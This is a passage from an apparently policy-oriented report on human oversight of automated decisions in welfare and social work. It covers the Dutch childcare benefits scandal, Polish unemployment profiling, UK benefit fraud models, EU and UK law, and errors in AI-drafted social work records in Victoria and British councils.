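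Parents could normally ask for a repayment plan based on what they could afford, but the tax authority refused if it decided they had acted with intent or gross negligence. Amnesty reports that it applied this label automatically to supposed fraudsters who had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. The parent in the example would then have had to repay €500 a month for two years. Officials told the responsible minister in 2019 that about two thirds of requests for a personal plan had been refused because of this label, often without a second official checking the decision.

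From 2013, the division also received €25 million a year for extra checks, on condition that it saved the same amount by paying out less in benefits to which people were not entitled. Reviewers who cleared a parent therefore did not help the division meet its savings target.

### Investigations of whole groups

A special team set up in 2013 looked for childcare agencies and other intermediaries that organized fraud. When the division suspected an agency, it could stop benefits for all the parents who used that agency, sometimes before examining any of them individually. Officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed, without any figures, that 80 percent of the parents were at fault and 20 percent were not. In the best-known investigation, CAF 11, they continued to pursue parents after concluding that the agency had not committed fraud.

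The team's weekly reports are the best evidence that officials presumed guilt. According to the Tweede Kamer inquiry, staff thought it unlikely that parents had acted in good faith or could prove their claims. The division handled objections slowly, and the official who reviewed an objection was not independent of the first decision. But the weekly reports concern group investigations, where staff already suspected the agency, so they do not show that officials treated applications flagged by the model the same way.

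The tax authority said it did not use the model to choose which groups to investigate, but it sometimes checked whether many parents in a group had high scores. High scores could therefore make a suspicion look better founded, even though citizenship was one of the model's inputs and the officials who handled flagged applications could not see what had produced the scores.

This helps to estimate the model's share of the harm. At 100 applications a month, officials would have reviewed about 7,200 flagged applications in six years, and would presumably have approved some of them. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Unless officials reviewed far more files above the 0.8 threshold, most of these parents must have been harmed in some other way. The strict repayment policy also predated the model. Amnesty itself describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal.

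Removing the software would therefore have left most of the system in place. If officials had known the reason for each flag, they would probably have cleared some parents sooner, but they could still have made a family repay the whole year's benefits over a missing signature.

### The families affected

The exact number of affected families is uncertain, because not everyone who came forward was necessarily a victim and some victims may not have come forward. Of the 42,000 parents who had come forward by June 2021, 19,000 had received at least €30,000 in compensation. Amnesty also counts about 70,000 children whom the government had compensated by then.

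Parents lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down. Statistics Netherlands counted more than a thousand children of affected parents who were placed in care between 2015 and 2020. This count does not show how many would have stayed at home without the debts, since families may have had other problems. But debt and eviction can make a home less stable, and a child protection worker might see the results without knowing that a benefits office had caused them.

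### Warnings that went unheeded

In March 2017 Palmen, a technical coordinator at the tax authority, wrote a memo on the CAF 11 investigation, telling the division's managers that they had made mistakes and should compensate the parents. The managers did not follow the advice, and nobody told the responsible minister, Eric Wiebes, about it.

That August, the National Ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families in the same investigation. A month later, parliament received an answer in Wiebes's name stating there was no sign the parents had suffered unnecessary harm. Wiebes told the inquiry this answer was "idiotic". Officials assured his successor, Menno Snel, that the division had changed how it stopped benefits. Snel treated CAF 11 as an isolated case and only began to doubt this in 2019.

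The memo came to light only during the 2020 inquiry, according to the record of a later Tweede Kamer debate. The government then commissioned the accounting firm PwC to trace what had happened to it (*Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'*, 2021). In the Tweede Kamer's *Aandachtspunten bij het PwC-rapport memo-Palmen* (2022), two members who examined PwC's findings for parliament listed occasions when officials should have produced the memo. It was missing from the material for an official advisory committee, from a timeline that parliament had requested, and from the documents supplied to the inquiry. The two members thought the memo would have changed the advisory committee's conclusions, which criticized the harshness of the system but not officials' conduct.

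In a letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Financiën (2022) agreed that acting on the memo at once could have prevented much misery. Like Colleen Taylor in Australia, Palmen had recognized the problem but lacked the power to stop it.

The 2020 inquiry offers several explanations for the delay. Courts had approved the strict rule, so officials could regard the results as lawful. The tax authority carried out the policy but another ministry was responsible for it, and each could wait for the other to propose a change. Officials also feared the cost, the legal consequences and the publicity. These explanations concern ministers and senior officials because parliament had excluded junior staff from the inquiry. Parliament had also excluded the use of nationality in risk profiles.

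Outside investigators also had trouble getting accurate information. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator it held no data on Dutch applicants' second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for checks. In April 2019 the division's director admitted that this was not correct or complete. The regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times, Nextens reports.

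A second, broader inquiry into fraud policy and public services ended with the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), or "blind to people and the law". In a Tweede Kamer debate about a year later, the opposition member Stultiens said the report's main message was a warning that another such scandal could happen tomorrow. Stultiens blamed this partly on officials' failure to take warnings seriously. The cabinet in office when the report appeared left the full response to its successor, and the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2024) sent that response to parliament more than nine months later.

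### Compensation and controls on algorithms

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. A flat payment spares parents from proving each loss, which would be difficult for people whom the authority had never told what they had supposedly done wrong. But in 2021 Amnesty objected that the scheme did not specifically compensate people for discrimination. It also reported that poor cooperation between agencies and changing political demands had slowed the process, and that some parents would have to wait years.

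The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in November 2021 for its use of nationality data, according to Computable. The fine was about a ninth of what the benefits division had been expected to save each year. The finance ministry had already told parliament that it accepted the regulator's findings (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

Amnesty asked for controls including a ban on unexplainable systems in benefit fraud detection, compulsory human rights assessments and a public register of government algorithms. The government opened a register in December 2022. An entry listing citizenship among the model's inputs could have alerted outsiders to the problem years earlier, if the agency had described the model honestly. But an official could not learn from a general description why the model had flagged a particular family.

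The use of risk profiles is still disputed. Amnesty International (2026) assessed government risk profiling under international human rights law, including a Dutch system for detecting social fraud. Amnesty says these systems have led to human rights violations in many cases, and it offers legal and scientific arguments that officials, lawyers and judges can use to challenge such systems.

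## Required human sign-off: Polish job centres, British benefit checks and the law

From 2014 to 2019, software in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. A counselor had to accept or change every result, whereas the Dutch tax authority sent officials only the riskiest applications. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also says that a person makes the final decision when its software flags a claim, and European law gives that human decision considerable weight.

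### How Poland sorted unemployed people

Poland's labor ministry promoted the tool as an objective replacement for counselors' subjective judgments. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe a questionnaire of 24 questions with fixed answers. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including the person's age, sex, education and time out of work. The counselor asked the other 16 questions in an interview and ticked the closest answers.

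Each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects. The software combined the points into two totals, for the person's "distance from the labor market" and their "readiness" to work, and compared these with fixed cut-offs. The shares in the last column come from HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018).

| Category | Judged employment potential | Help available | Share of unemployed people |
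|---|---|---|---|
| Profile I | Highest | Mainly job referrals, with some extras such as start-up grants | 2% |
| Profile II | Average | The full range of programs | 65% |
| Profile III | Lowest | Almost none of the regular programs, only special schemes that few offices ran | 33% |

Officials set the cut-offs to produce a target split, not from evidence about who would find work. Internal ministry documents show that they adjusted the formula until it divided a pilot sample roughly 20–60–20 across the three profiles, partly for economic reasons. In 2015 they changed the target to 15–70–15. The ministry estimated that this would change the category of more than 10 percent of unemployed people, or hundreds of thousands of people.

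Someone could therefore move from one profile to another even if nothing in their life had changed. A counselor interviewing that person could not see this, because the ministry kept the formula secret until an administrative court ruled in 2016 that it was public information.

### Why counselors rarely changed the result

Counselors changed the profile in only 0.58 percent of cases, according to ministry figures that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Their later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), puts the share below 4 percent. The two figures may cover different periods, but both show that staff accepted at least 96 percent of results.

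Almost half of counselors (49.3 percent) had changed a profile at least once, so not knowing how does not explain the low rate of changes. But the average counselor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, and changing 0.58 percent of their profiles means one or two changes for the whole caseload.

A counselor could accept a profile without explanation but had to type a justification to change it, which took time and which the ministry could inspect. The software also displayed a highlighted warning that it recorded all such changes. Allegheny County's supervisors faced a similar imbalance when they closed high-risk reports.

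One short-staffed Polish office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. Interviewing 65 people at that pace takes more than seven and a half hours without a break. Nationally, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69 percent took four minutes or less in 2015. A four-minute interview leaves 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions, so counselors probably skipped some and guessed the answers. If writing a justification for disagreeing with the software took another four minutes, it would have doubled the length of the appointment.

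### Discretion that the override rate missed

Counselors still had a lot of influence, because they chose which answers to enter. The list of 22 reasons why a person might struggle to find work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. One counselor described ticking "too much competition" for a homeless person whose main problem was having no address, and "lack of job-seeking skills" for one with poor hygiene.

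Human discretion is not always more generous than the software. Some staff made sure that a homeless person was put in Profile III whatever the score. They may have thought this realistic, but it cut the person off from most of the help on offer.

Unemployed people could rarely correct a bad answer. The ministry advised counselors to hide the questionnaire and its answer options in case people tried to manipulate the result, and some people did not know that the interview was used to sort them. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, reports that despite this secrecy, the questionnaire eventually circulated online, and some people gave the answers that led to Profile III so that the office would leave them alone.

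GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many counselors treated the computer's result as final, while others treated it as one part of a broader assessment and sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the person. Counselors who picked answers to reach a particular profile left no record of an override, like the American caseworkers who changed children's CANS scores.

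### What a low override rate can prove

Counselors changed the profile in fewer than 1 percent of cases. Mileszyk and Tarkowski (2020), in *Automating Society Report 2020*, argue that this shows how strongly the tool influenced final decisions. It may well have had a strong influence, but counselors would also have changed few profiles if they had agreed with nearly all of them, or if they had already steered the result through the answers they ticked.

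Nor does a low rate show that oversight failed, since a reviewer should leave a correct result alone. What the rate does provide is an upper limit on how many errors staff could have corrected:

largest possible share of errors corrected = override rate ÷ error rate

The table applies this to both Polish figures. It assumes, generously, that every change corrected a mistake.

| Share of profiles that were wrong | Most that staff could have corrected, at 0.58% changed | Most that staff could have corrected, at 4% changed |
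|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | All | All |
| 2% | 29% | All |
| 10% | 6% | 40% |
| 20% | 3% | 20% |

Nobody measured how often the profiles were wrong, so the case against the counselors' oversight depends on indirect evidence. The counselors may have done an excellent job if one profile in 200 was wrong, but if one in five was wrong, they missed at least 80 percent of the errors and perhaps 97 percent.

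That evidence is fairly strong. Poland's state auditors reported in 2019 that, in most of the offices they inspected, unemployed people had trouble understanding some of the questions. The suggested answers were also open to interpretation. The auditors concluded that these problems made it harder to establish a person's real situation and could lead to the wrong profile. Interviews also lasted only four minutes, and the list of obstacles omitted homelessness, so an error rate below 1 percent seems very unlikely.

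Staff also complained that the types of help attached to each profile were unsuitable, a problem that overrides could not settle. In a 2016 ministry survey of 327 employment offices, 87.8 percent made this complaint, and about 45 percent said profiling did not help them direct support better. A counselor might agree that someone belonged in Profile III and still think the person needed a training course, but the only way around the rule was to record a profile the counselor believed to be false.

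The ministry could have measured the error rate with little staff time. If experienced counselors had interviewed 400 randomly chosen people again for half an hour each, without seeing the first result, the interviews would have taken 200 hours across the whole country. They would have shown how often the short interview produced a different profile from a careful one. Testing the formula itself would have required following people to see who found work and whether the help made a difference. The ministry tried the questionnaire on almost 6,000 people in 24 offices in 2013, so it could have done both before the launch.

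### The ruling that ended profiling

The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, campaigned against the system and persuaded the human rights commissioner to take it to the Constitutional Tribunal. The commissioner's main complaints, made in December 2016, were that people had no proper way to appeal against their profile and that the government had set the rules on personal data by ministerial regulation instead of an act of parliament.

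The minister replied that people could ask for a new profile at any time, and argued that an appeal body could not sensibly review a conversation that nobody had recorded. The lack of a record did make review difficult, but it could equally have been a reason to keep better records.

In the Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018), the judges unanimously rejected the first complaint and upheld the second. They held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile, but that parliament had to decide what data the offices could use. They gave the government 12 months before the unlawful provision lapsed. Parliament abolished profiling from June 15, 2019.

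The Tribunal therefore did not address whether the counselors' review worked. The data protection inspector had come closer to the question in a submission to the Tribunal, warning that the law did not rule out profiling by automated processing alone and lacked the safeguards EU law requires in such cases.

Employment offices kept the questionnaire as an optional aid. Counselors can now enter answers in their own words and no longer have to calculate a score. The software still uses the old formula for the two totals, but counselors can now offer any type of help the law provides for, whatever the totals are.

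### Britain's benefit models

DWP uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. These are loans to people waiting, usually for about five weeks, for their first payment of the main working-age benefit. The model scores each request and sends the riskiest to a caseworker, who decides whether to pay. In 2023 the National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported that DWP was piloting similar models for other common types of fraud. The auditors added that the department had only a limited ability to test them for unfair effects, partly because it lacked data on many claimants' characteristics.

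DWP's own fairness analysis, dated February 2024, found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the advances model selected. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the document under freedom of information law, but the details of which groups were worse off were blacked out. The analysis did not cover race, sex or religion. DWP nevertheless saw no immediate concern about discrimination, largely because a person always made the final decision.

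That answer does not address the disparity, which arises before the caseworker sees the claim. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 honest applicants, and the model flags 50 people in the first and 100 in the second. A perfect caseworker clears all 150 and nobody loses money in the end, but people in the second group are twice as likely to wait longer for a loan they may need for food or rent. The caseworker cannot see this pattern because it appears only when many claims are compared across groups.

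An older DWP model chose housing benefit claims for local councils to review. About two thirds of the claims it marked as high risk turned out to be legitimate, according to figures obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch and reported by *The Guardian* in June 2024. Over three years, more than 200,000 people went through an unnecessary check. These checks cost about £4.4 million in staff time, or roughly £22 a person.

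A model that is right one time in three may still be useful if random checks would find mistakes far less often. The reviewers also seem to have done their job, since the false flags are known only because councils checked the claims and found nothing wrong. But the £22 covers only the officials' time. The department's accounts don't include the time claimants spent finding documents or their worry about rent.

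Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, argues that who bears the burden of false flags best indicates whether a welfare system is working to support people or to control them. When payment waits for the review, claimants bear that burden, because those wrongly flagged have to wait for their money even if the caseworker corrects every mistake the model makes. A department could take on some of the burden itself by paying small advances immediately and checking them afterwards, although it would lose some money to fraud.

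Members of parliament have not accepted human review as a sufficient answer. In January 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, said DWP had not done enough to understand how machine learning affected claimants or to assure them of fair treatment. To settle whether claimants are treated fairly, DWP would need to publish how many people in each group the model flags, how many of them caseworkers clear, and how long those people wait.

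### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards. An agency can also avoid the restriction by having a person decide, but EU regulators' guidance says that person's involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

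The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

On that reasoning, Poland's 0.58 percent would have been awkward for the government, because it suggests that counselors drew strongly on the software's result. The Dutch benefits model might have raised the same question, although Dutch officials could make further inquiries before deciding. Both systems had ended before the judgment. The legal test also differs from the override gap in the first section. A court asks whether the person or the software really made the decision, and it can find that the software did even if every decision was right.

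Agencies still have little guidance on what counts as meaningful human intervention. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), draws on official guidelines, research, some court decisions and the experience of the authority's staff. It includes a complaint that precedents are scarce.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This category includes systems that public authorities use to decide on benefits and services. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the agency using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. These duties were originally due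 to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date for such systems to December 2, 2027.

The Act sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload, so an agency could train its staff about automation bias and still give them only four minutes per case. It also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Poland's points table and Australia's income averaging would probably both fall outside it, although they caused many of the same problems as a trained model.

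Britain, by contrast, now allows more fully automated decisions than before. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. People must be able to learn about such decisions, respond, contest them and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which many benefit decisions involve.

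"Meaningful" is a useful addition to the law, but the new definition leaves the word's meaning largely open, and ministers can make regulations about what counts. For DWP, the harder cases may arise before the final decision. If a flag automatically holds up a payment for weeks, a claimant could argue that the delay is itself a significant decision and that no person made it.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

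The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules of this kind are based on a mistaken view of what people can do. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some ban fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the software's recommendations, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All of them rely on people being able to tell when the software is wrong.

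Green argues that the evidence contradicts this. In experiments, people often follow an algorithm's poor advice and reject its good advice, and explaining how it reached its answer does not reliably help. Telling people to use discretion can also introduce new bias, as when judges depart from a risk score more readily for defendants of one race than another.

The second, political part of the argument is that a rule promising protection that staff cannot deliver makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. It also lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility by blaming the official who approved the decision, who usually has the least power to fix the software. DWP offered the kind of reassurance that worries Green when it responded to a fairness finding about its model by pointing to the caseworker's role.

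Green would replace this with *institutional oversight*. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce empirical evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public and its elected representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if they approved it.

In Poland, the first stage would have required the ministry to show that a counselor could recognize a wrong profile in a five-minute interview, which it would have struggled to do. The second stage would have brought the 20–60–20 target into public debate, where members of parliament could have asked why the number of people with poor prospects was fixed in advance.

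The AI Act requires a public authority to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights and describe the human oversight it plans before first using the system. But the authority doesn't have to provide evidence that the oversight works, and no vote is required.

### How well the argument holds up

Green's first claim, that people are unable to do useful oversight, is too strong, because people in some offices can do it. The best evidence comes from child welfare. Allegheny County's screeners investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and in the Colorado hospital study, teams with a score probably did no worse than the tool would have done alone.

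Those staff had advantages that Polish counselors lacked, including a family's full records and, in Colorado, time for discussion. *How context matters* (2025), a study of frontline oversight in the Polish system, criticizes earlier research for focusing on the limits of human thinking. It identifies four other influences: policy, the organization, staff professionalism and the technology. An agency can change all four but can do little about human psychology.

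This reply qualifies Green's argument more than it refutes it, because Green asks agencies to prove that their particular form of oversight works, and Allegheny could have offered some proof. The disagreement is mainly about whether to assume, as most current laws do, that a trained official with the power to override is a safeguard, or to assume the opposite until the agency shows otherwise, as Green would. Given the records of Poland, Michigan and the Netherlands, Green's assumption looks safer for systems that process people in bulk.

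Institutional oversight can also miss errors in individual cases. A parliament can reject a bad formula, but it will not see the letter in which one claimant's employer explains a late payment. Catching such errors requires someone to look at the case. Reviewers often do this poorly, but removing them could make things worse. Michigan reversed a far larger share of its fully automated fraud findings than of those with staff involvement, although the two groups of cases differed.

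Elected politicians also can't properly judge a system if the information they receive is misleading or incomplete. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a misleading proposal, and Poland's parliament voted for profiling without seeing the formula. Green's second stage would therefore need to give outsiders the right to inspect the rules and test results, or an agency could pass it by describing its system favorably.

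Evidence collected before a launch can also go out of date, because a tool's effect on decisions can fade, as it did in the western US county. In *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, Levitina (2024) argues for keeping human oversight but assessing its effectiveness continuously and rigorously. She warns that oversight may otherwise fail to protect people or even leave them worse off. A September 2025 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, examines common flawed assumptions about human oversight and proposes practical safeguards, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

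Levitina's and Green's proposals complement each other. An agency could test its reviewers before launch, then have experienced staff re-examine a random sample of cases every few months. If the reviewers were missing most of the errors, the agency would have to give them more time or stop using the tool. None of the laws described here clearly requires this re-examination, and an agency that never looks for errors can keep citing a low override rate as a sign that the software works.

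## AI-written social work records in Australia and Britain

A social worker who signs an AI-written record approves every sentence in it, which is more than the single category a Polish employment counselor approved by accepting a profile. In 2023 a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to help write a court report. The report presented evidence of danger to a young child as a sign of good parenting, and both the worker and a manager approved it. Many British councils have since adopted AI note-takers, and social workers there have found errors ranging from misspelled names to a suicide risk that nobody had mentioned.

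### The Victorian court report

*Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), published by the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), describes the worker's draft of a Protection Application Report. Such reports help the Children's Court decide whether a child needs protection. The child's parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. One passage recorded that the father had used a child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed the parents' care for the child's development.

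A careful reader could have found this case-level error because both passages were in the same document. The worker claimed to check and edit ChatGPT's text. The team manager reviewed and signed off the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a legal officer in the department read it and noticed odd language and a weak risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and submitted a new one. OVIC found that the errors had not changed any decision about the child.

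The legal officer became suspicious partly because of the writing style. The department later listed other clues, including American spelling, nonsensical sentences and overly positive descriptions of the adults. These clues may not last, because software that writes in an agency's own style removes them. Reviewers would then have to spot errors from the content alone.

The worker admitted using ChatGPT for case notes, letters and two court reports, to save time and look more professional. Colleagues had known for at least three months. Senior staff reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled in a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100. The count is uncertain because reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether bad writing came from software or from the unit's generally poor practice. The reviewers thought none of the other documents had distorted the risk to a child as badly.

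ChatGPT use extended well beyond one unit. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees opened the ChatGPT website between July and December 2023. The department could not tell from its logs what they had typed, and when it emailed them asking for examples of useful and safe work, only ten replied.

The department had no specific rules for these tools when the worker drafted the report, in about September 2023. Guidance followed in October, telling staff not to enter client information or use the tools for child protection questions. OVIC judged that guidance alone was too weak for such work. In September 2024 it ordered the department to:

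- forbid child protection staff to use web-based AI text tools in their work
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini
- scan regularly for similar tools and block those too
- prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
- notify OVIC as it completed each step
- report every six months on how well the controls worked

The department accepted that it had broken privacy rules but called the case an isolated incident. Its own review makes that hard to believe, even if some of the 100 cases were false alarms.

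The compulsory blocks ran until November 5, 2026. OVIC's notice set no end date for the ban on staff use, and the privacy rules behind it still apply, so the end of the blocks does not by itself allow staff to use these tools on cases. A network block cannot stop staff from using the tools on personal phones, and the order did not address the paperwork that had made ChatGPT attractive.

### How speech becomes a case record

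British councils have mostly turned to tools that work from recorded conversations. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that 85 local authorities were using one such tool in 2025. In an early 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, explained how his staff use a tool called Magic Notes.

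The social worker records the visit on a phone, and software transcribes it. The worker then chooses a template, such as a case note or a supervision record, and a language model drafts text to fit it. The worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system.

Errors can enter at each stage. According to the University of Melbourne's *About Automatic Speech Recognition*, speech recognition software extracts features from the sound, predicts each symbol partly from the ones before it, and produces several possible wordings ranked by probability. It can therefore output a common phrase instead of the unusual one that someone said. The University of Surrey gives a court example in which standard software transcribed "my lady" as "melody". Training a system on 139 hours of hearings and on legal documents cut errors by up to 9 percent compared with leading commercial software, but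 most of the errors remained.

The software may also need to work out who said each sentence. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said at the webinar that recordings are worse when members of a large family shout over each other, and that hospital recordings are generally poor.

The template affects what the language model leaves out. Morgan said that a "general meeting" template may keep remarks about the weather or football, while a formal supervision template removes them from the same conversation. Leaving out small talk is usually helpful, but it can also remove a child's passing remark that later turns out to matter.

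The following examples come from an invented visit to a boy, his mother and his grandmother.

| Error | What someone said | What the draft says | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishearing | Mother: "I'm off the methadone." | Mother is on methadone. | The recording, or the worker's memory |
| Wrong speaker | Grandmother: "I sometimes leave him on his own." | Mother sometimes leaves him on his own. | The recording, or the worker's memory |
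| Omission | Boy: "I don't like it when Dan stays over." | Nothing | The full transcript, or the worker's memory |
| Hallucination | Mother: "I'm exhausted." | Mother reported suicidal thoughts. | Searching the transcript for the statement |
| Change of tone | Mother: "I lost it and screamed at him." | Mother had difficulty regulating her emotions. | Comparing the draft with her words |

Checking the draft against the transcript would miss the first error, because the transcript would contain it too, and might miss the second. The worker's memory is therefore an important safeguard. Unlike a manager who reads the record later, a social worker who was in the room has a source of information that the software has not altered, as did Allegheny County's screeners, who could open the original records.

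Dumfries and Galloway has its supplier delete transcripts after at most 90 days. This protects privacy, but a parent who disputes a record a year later has no transcript to compare it with. The same was true of handwritten notes, although those contained only what the worker chose to write.

Morgan compares the tool to a Dictaphone and a typist. Researchers quoted in Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* say similar tools in healthcare work more like another clinician in the room, because they select material and bring in assumptions. That comparison suits the drafting stage better, since a typist does not decide what to leave out. Morgan's comparison fits when social workers use only the transcript or dictate their own notes in the car after a visit.

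### What social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where Parker is associate director, published a study in February 2026 under the same title as Parker's article. Its researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used AI note-takers. They also spoke to council managers and industry and university experts. The study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to a summary by CASCAIDr (2026), an organization that works on care law.

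Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the tools halved the time they spent producing documents, which could save several hours a week, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes. Bruff described people working normal hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes, and some neurodivergent staff found the work easier to manage. These accounts are good evidence that the tools can help, but they come from a small group who had used them, and colleagues who had refused might have been less positive.

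The same people described serious errors. In one case, a draft recorded suicidal thoughts that the client had never mentioned. The social worker caught the error and said it could have had "implications further on down the road" if it had reached the case note, according to the British Association of Social Workers article *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that false warnings of this kind have appeared in official records, but in the case Bruff described, the worker removed the warning before it reached the record.

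Other drafts contained the wrong names or gibberish. One discussed the weather and someone's pets when the social worker wanted it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Another social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. A hurried reader is more likely to spot a wrong name than an omitted family argument or a slightly colder description of a child.

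Social workers varied widely in how carefully they checked the AI drafts. Some went through the draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent about two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted it into the council's system. Nobody interviewed thought that errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen apparent AI errors in their colleagues' work. Some interviewees were probably wrong about their own records, since they would not have known about errors they had missed.

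The study therefore cannot show how often checking fails. The best-documented errors are those that someone noticed, as in Victoria, where the known errors first came to light through one alert legal officer. To find the rate, a researcher would have to compare finished records with recordings and count the false statements and omissions that remained.

Even that comparison could miss an error that shows only across many summaries. Parker warns that a slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a false statement. If a tool described men's care needs as "complex" and women's similar needs as "manageable", each summary might look reasonable on its own.

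### What councils have measured

Dumfries and Galloway has one of the clearer estimates of time saved. Before adopting Magic Notes, the council found that its children and families staff worked an average of nine unpaid hours a week and spent about a third of their time on administration. It then tried the tool in its adult support and protection team, which had many vacancies. Morgan told CELCIS that staff reports and data showed savings of "up to nine hours a week on average".

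That phrase leaves it unclear whether nine hours was the average or the maximum. Nine hours would be a very large average. If staff worked 46 hours a week, including the overtime, and spent a third of that on administration, they had about 15 hours of it, and saving nine would remove almost 60 percent. The most enthusiastic people in the Ada Lovelace study reported halving their document work, not all their administration. But the pilot covered a different team, whose paperwork may have been heavier.

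The council trained 1,100 staff and had about 300 regular users nine or ten months into the wider rollout. Morgan did not make the tool compulsory, and people who choose to use it may save more time than their colleagues would, so the council should be cautious about assuming the same savings for everyone. The council planned to repeat its original study of working time after a full year, which should give a better estimate of the time saved than asking staff.

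Evidence about accuracy is much weaker. CASCAIDr reports that councils mostly evaluate the tools by hours saved, assessments completed and waiting lists. A few better-resourced councils evaluated them in more detail and involved people with experience of care. But Parker writes that councils have no detailed information comparing the tools' accuracy or bias. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* quotes the study's description of current approaches to ethics and evaluation as "limited and light-touch".

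Parker concedes that a checked AI record could be as good as a stretched social worker's own notes, or better. Morgan said his notes had become shorter and less revealing as he gained experience and had less time. A fair test would therefore have to compare AI-assisted records with the rushed notes social workers actually write. A council could record 50 visits with consent, ask an independent social worker to list the important facts in each recording, and compare both kinds of record with the list.

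The British government has built its own tool for councils, called Minute (Parker, 2025, *Transcribing trust*). The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to extend its trials to more councils and judge the results on more than time saved.

### Whether checking leaves any time saved

An estimate of time saved means little unless it includes checking:

net minutes saved per record = minutes to write by hand − minutes to run the tool − minutes to check the draft

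Suppose a social worker makes 12 one-hour visits a week and used to spend 45 minutes writing up each one. Setting up the tool and filing the result takes five minutes. These figures are illustrative, as are the 20- and 40-minute checks below. But interviewees in the Ada Lovelace study reported checks of about two minutes and an hour.

| How the worker checks the draft | Minutes per check | Net saving per record | Net saving per week |
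|---|---|---|---|
| Skims it for glaring errors | 2 | 38 minutes | 7.6 hours |
| Compares the most serious statements with the transcript | 20 | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Reads the whole transcript | 40 | None | None |
| Listens to the whole recording | 60 | −20 minutes | −4 hours |

The 40 minutes for reading the transcript is realistic. At 150 words a minute, an hour's conversation produces 9,000 words, which would take 36 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, not counting corrections. A council that wants accurate records and still wants to save time therefore needs to check selectively. Social workers could note the main points straight after the visit, to guard against omissions, and then check any statement about injury, self-harm or abuse against the transcript. No one has tested how many errors this would catch.

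Managers may also use the saved time for extra visits. If each one takes 90 minutes with travel, and the social worker's total hours stay the same, the time left to check each record is

minutes per check = (540 − 90*n*) ÷ (12 + *n*) − 5

where *n* is the number of extra visits a week and 540 is the number of minutes the worker used to spend writing up the original 12.

| Extra visits per week | Minutes left to check each record |
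|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 21 |
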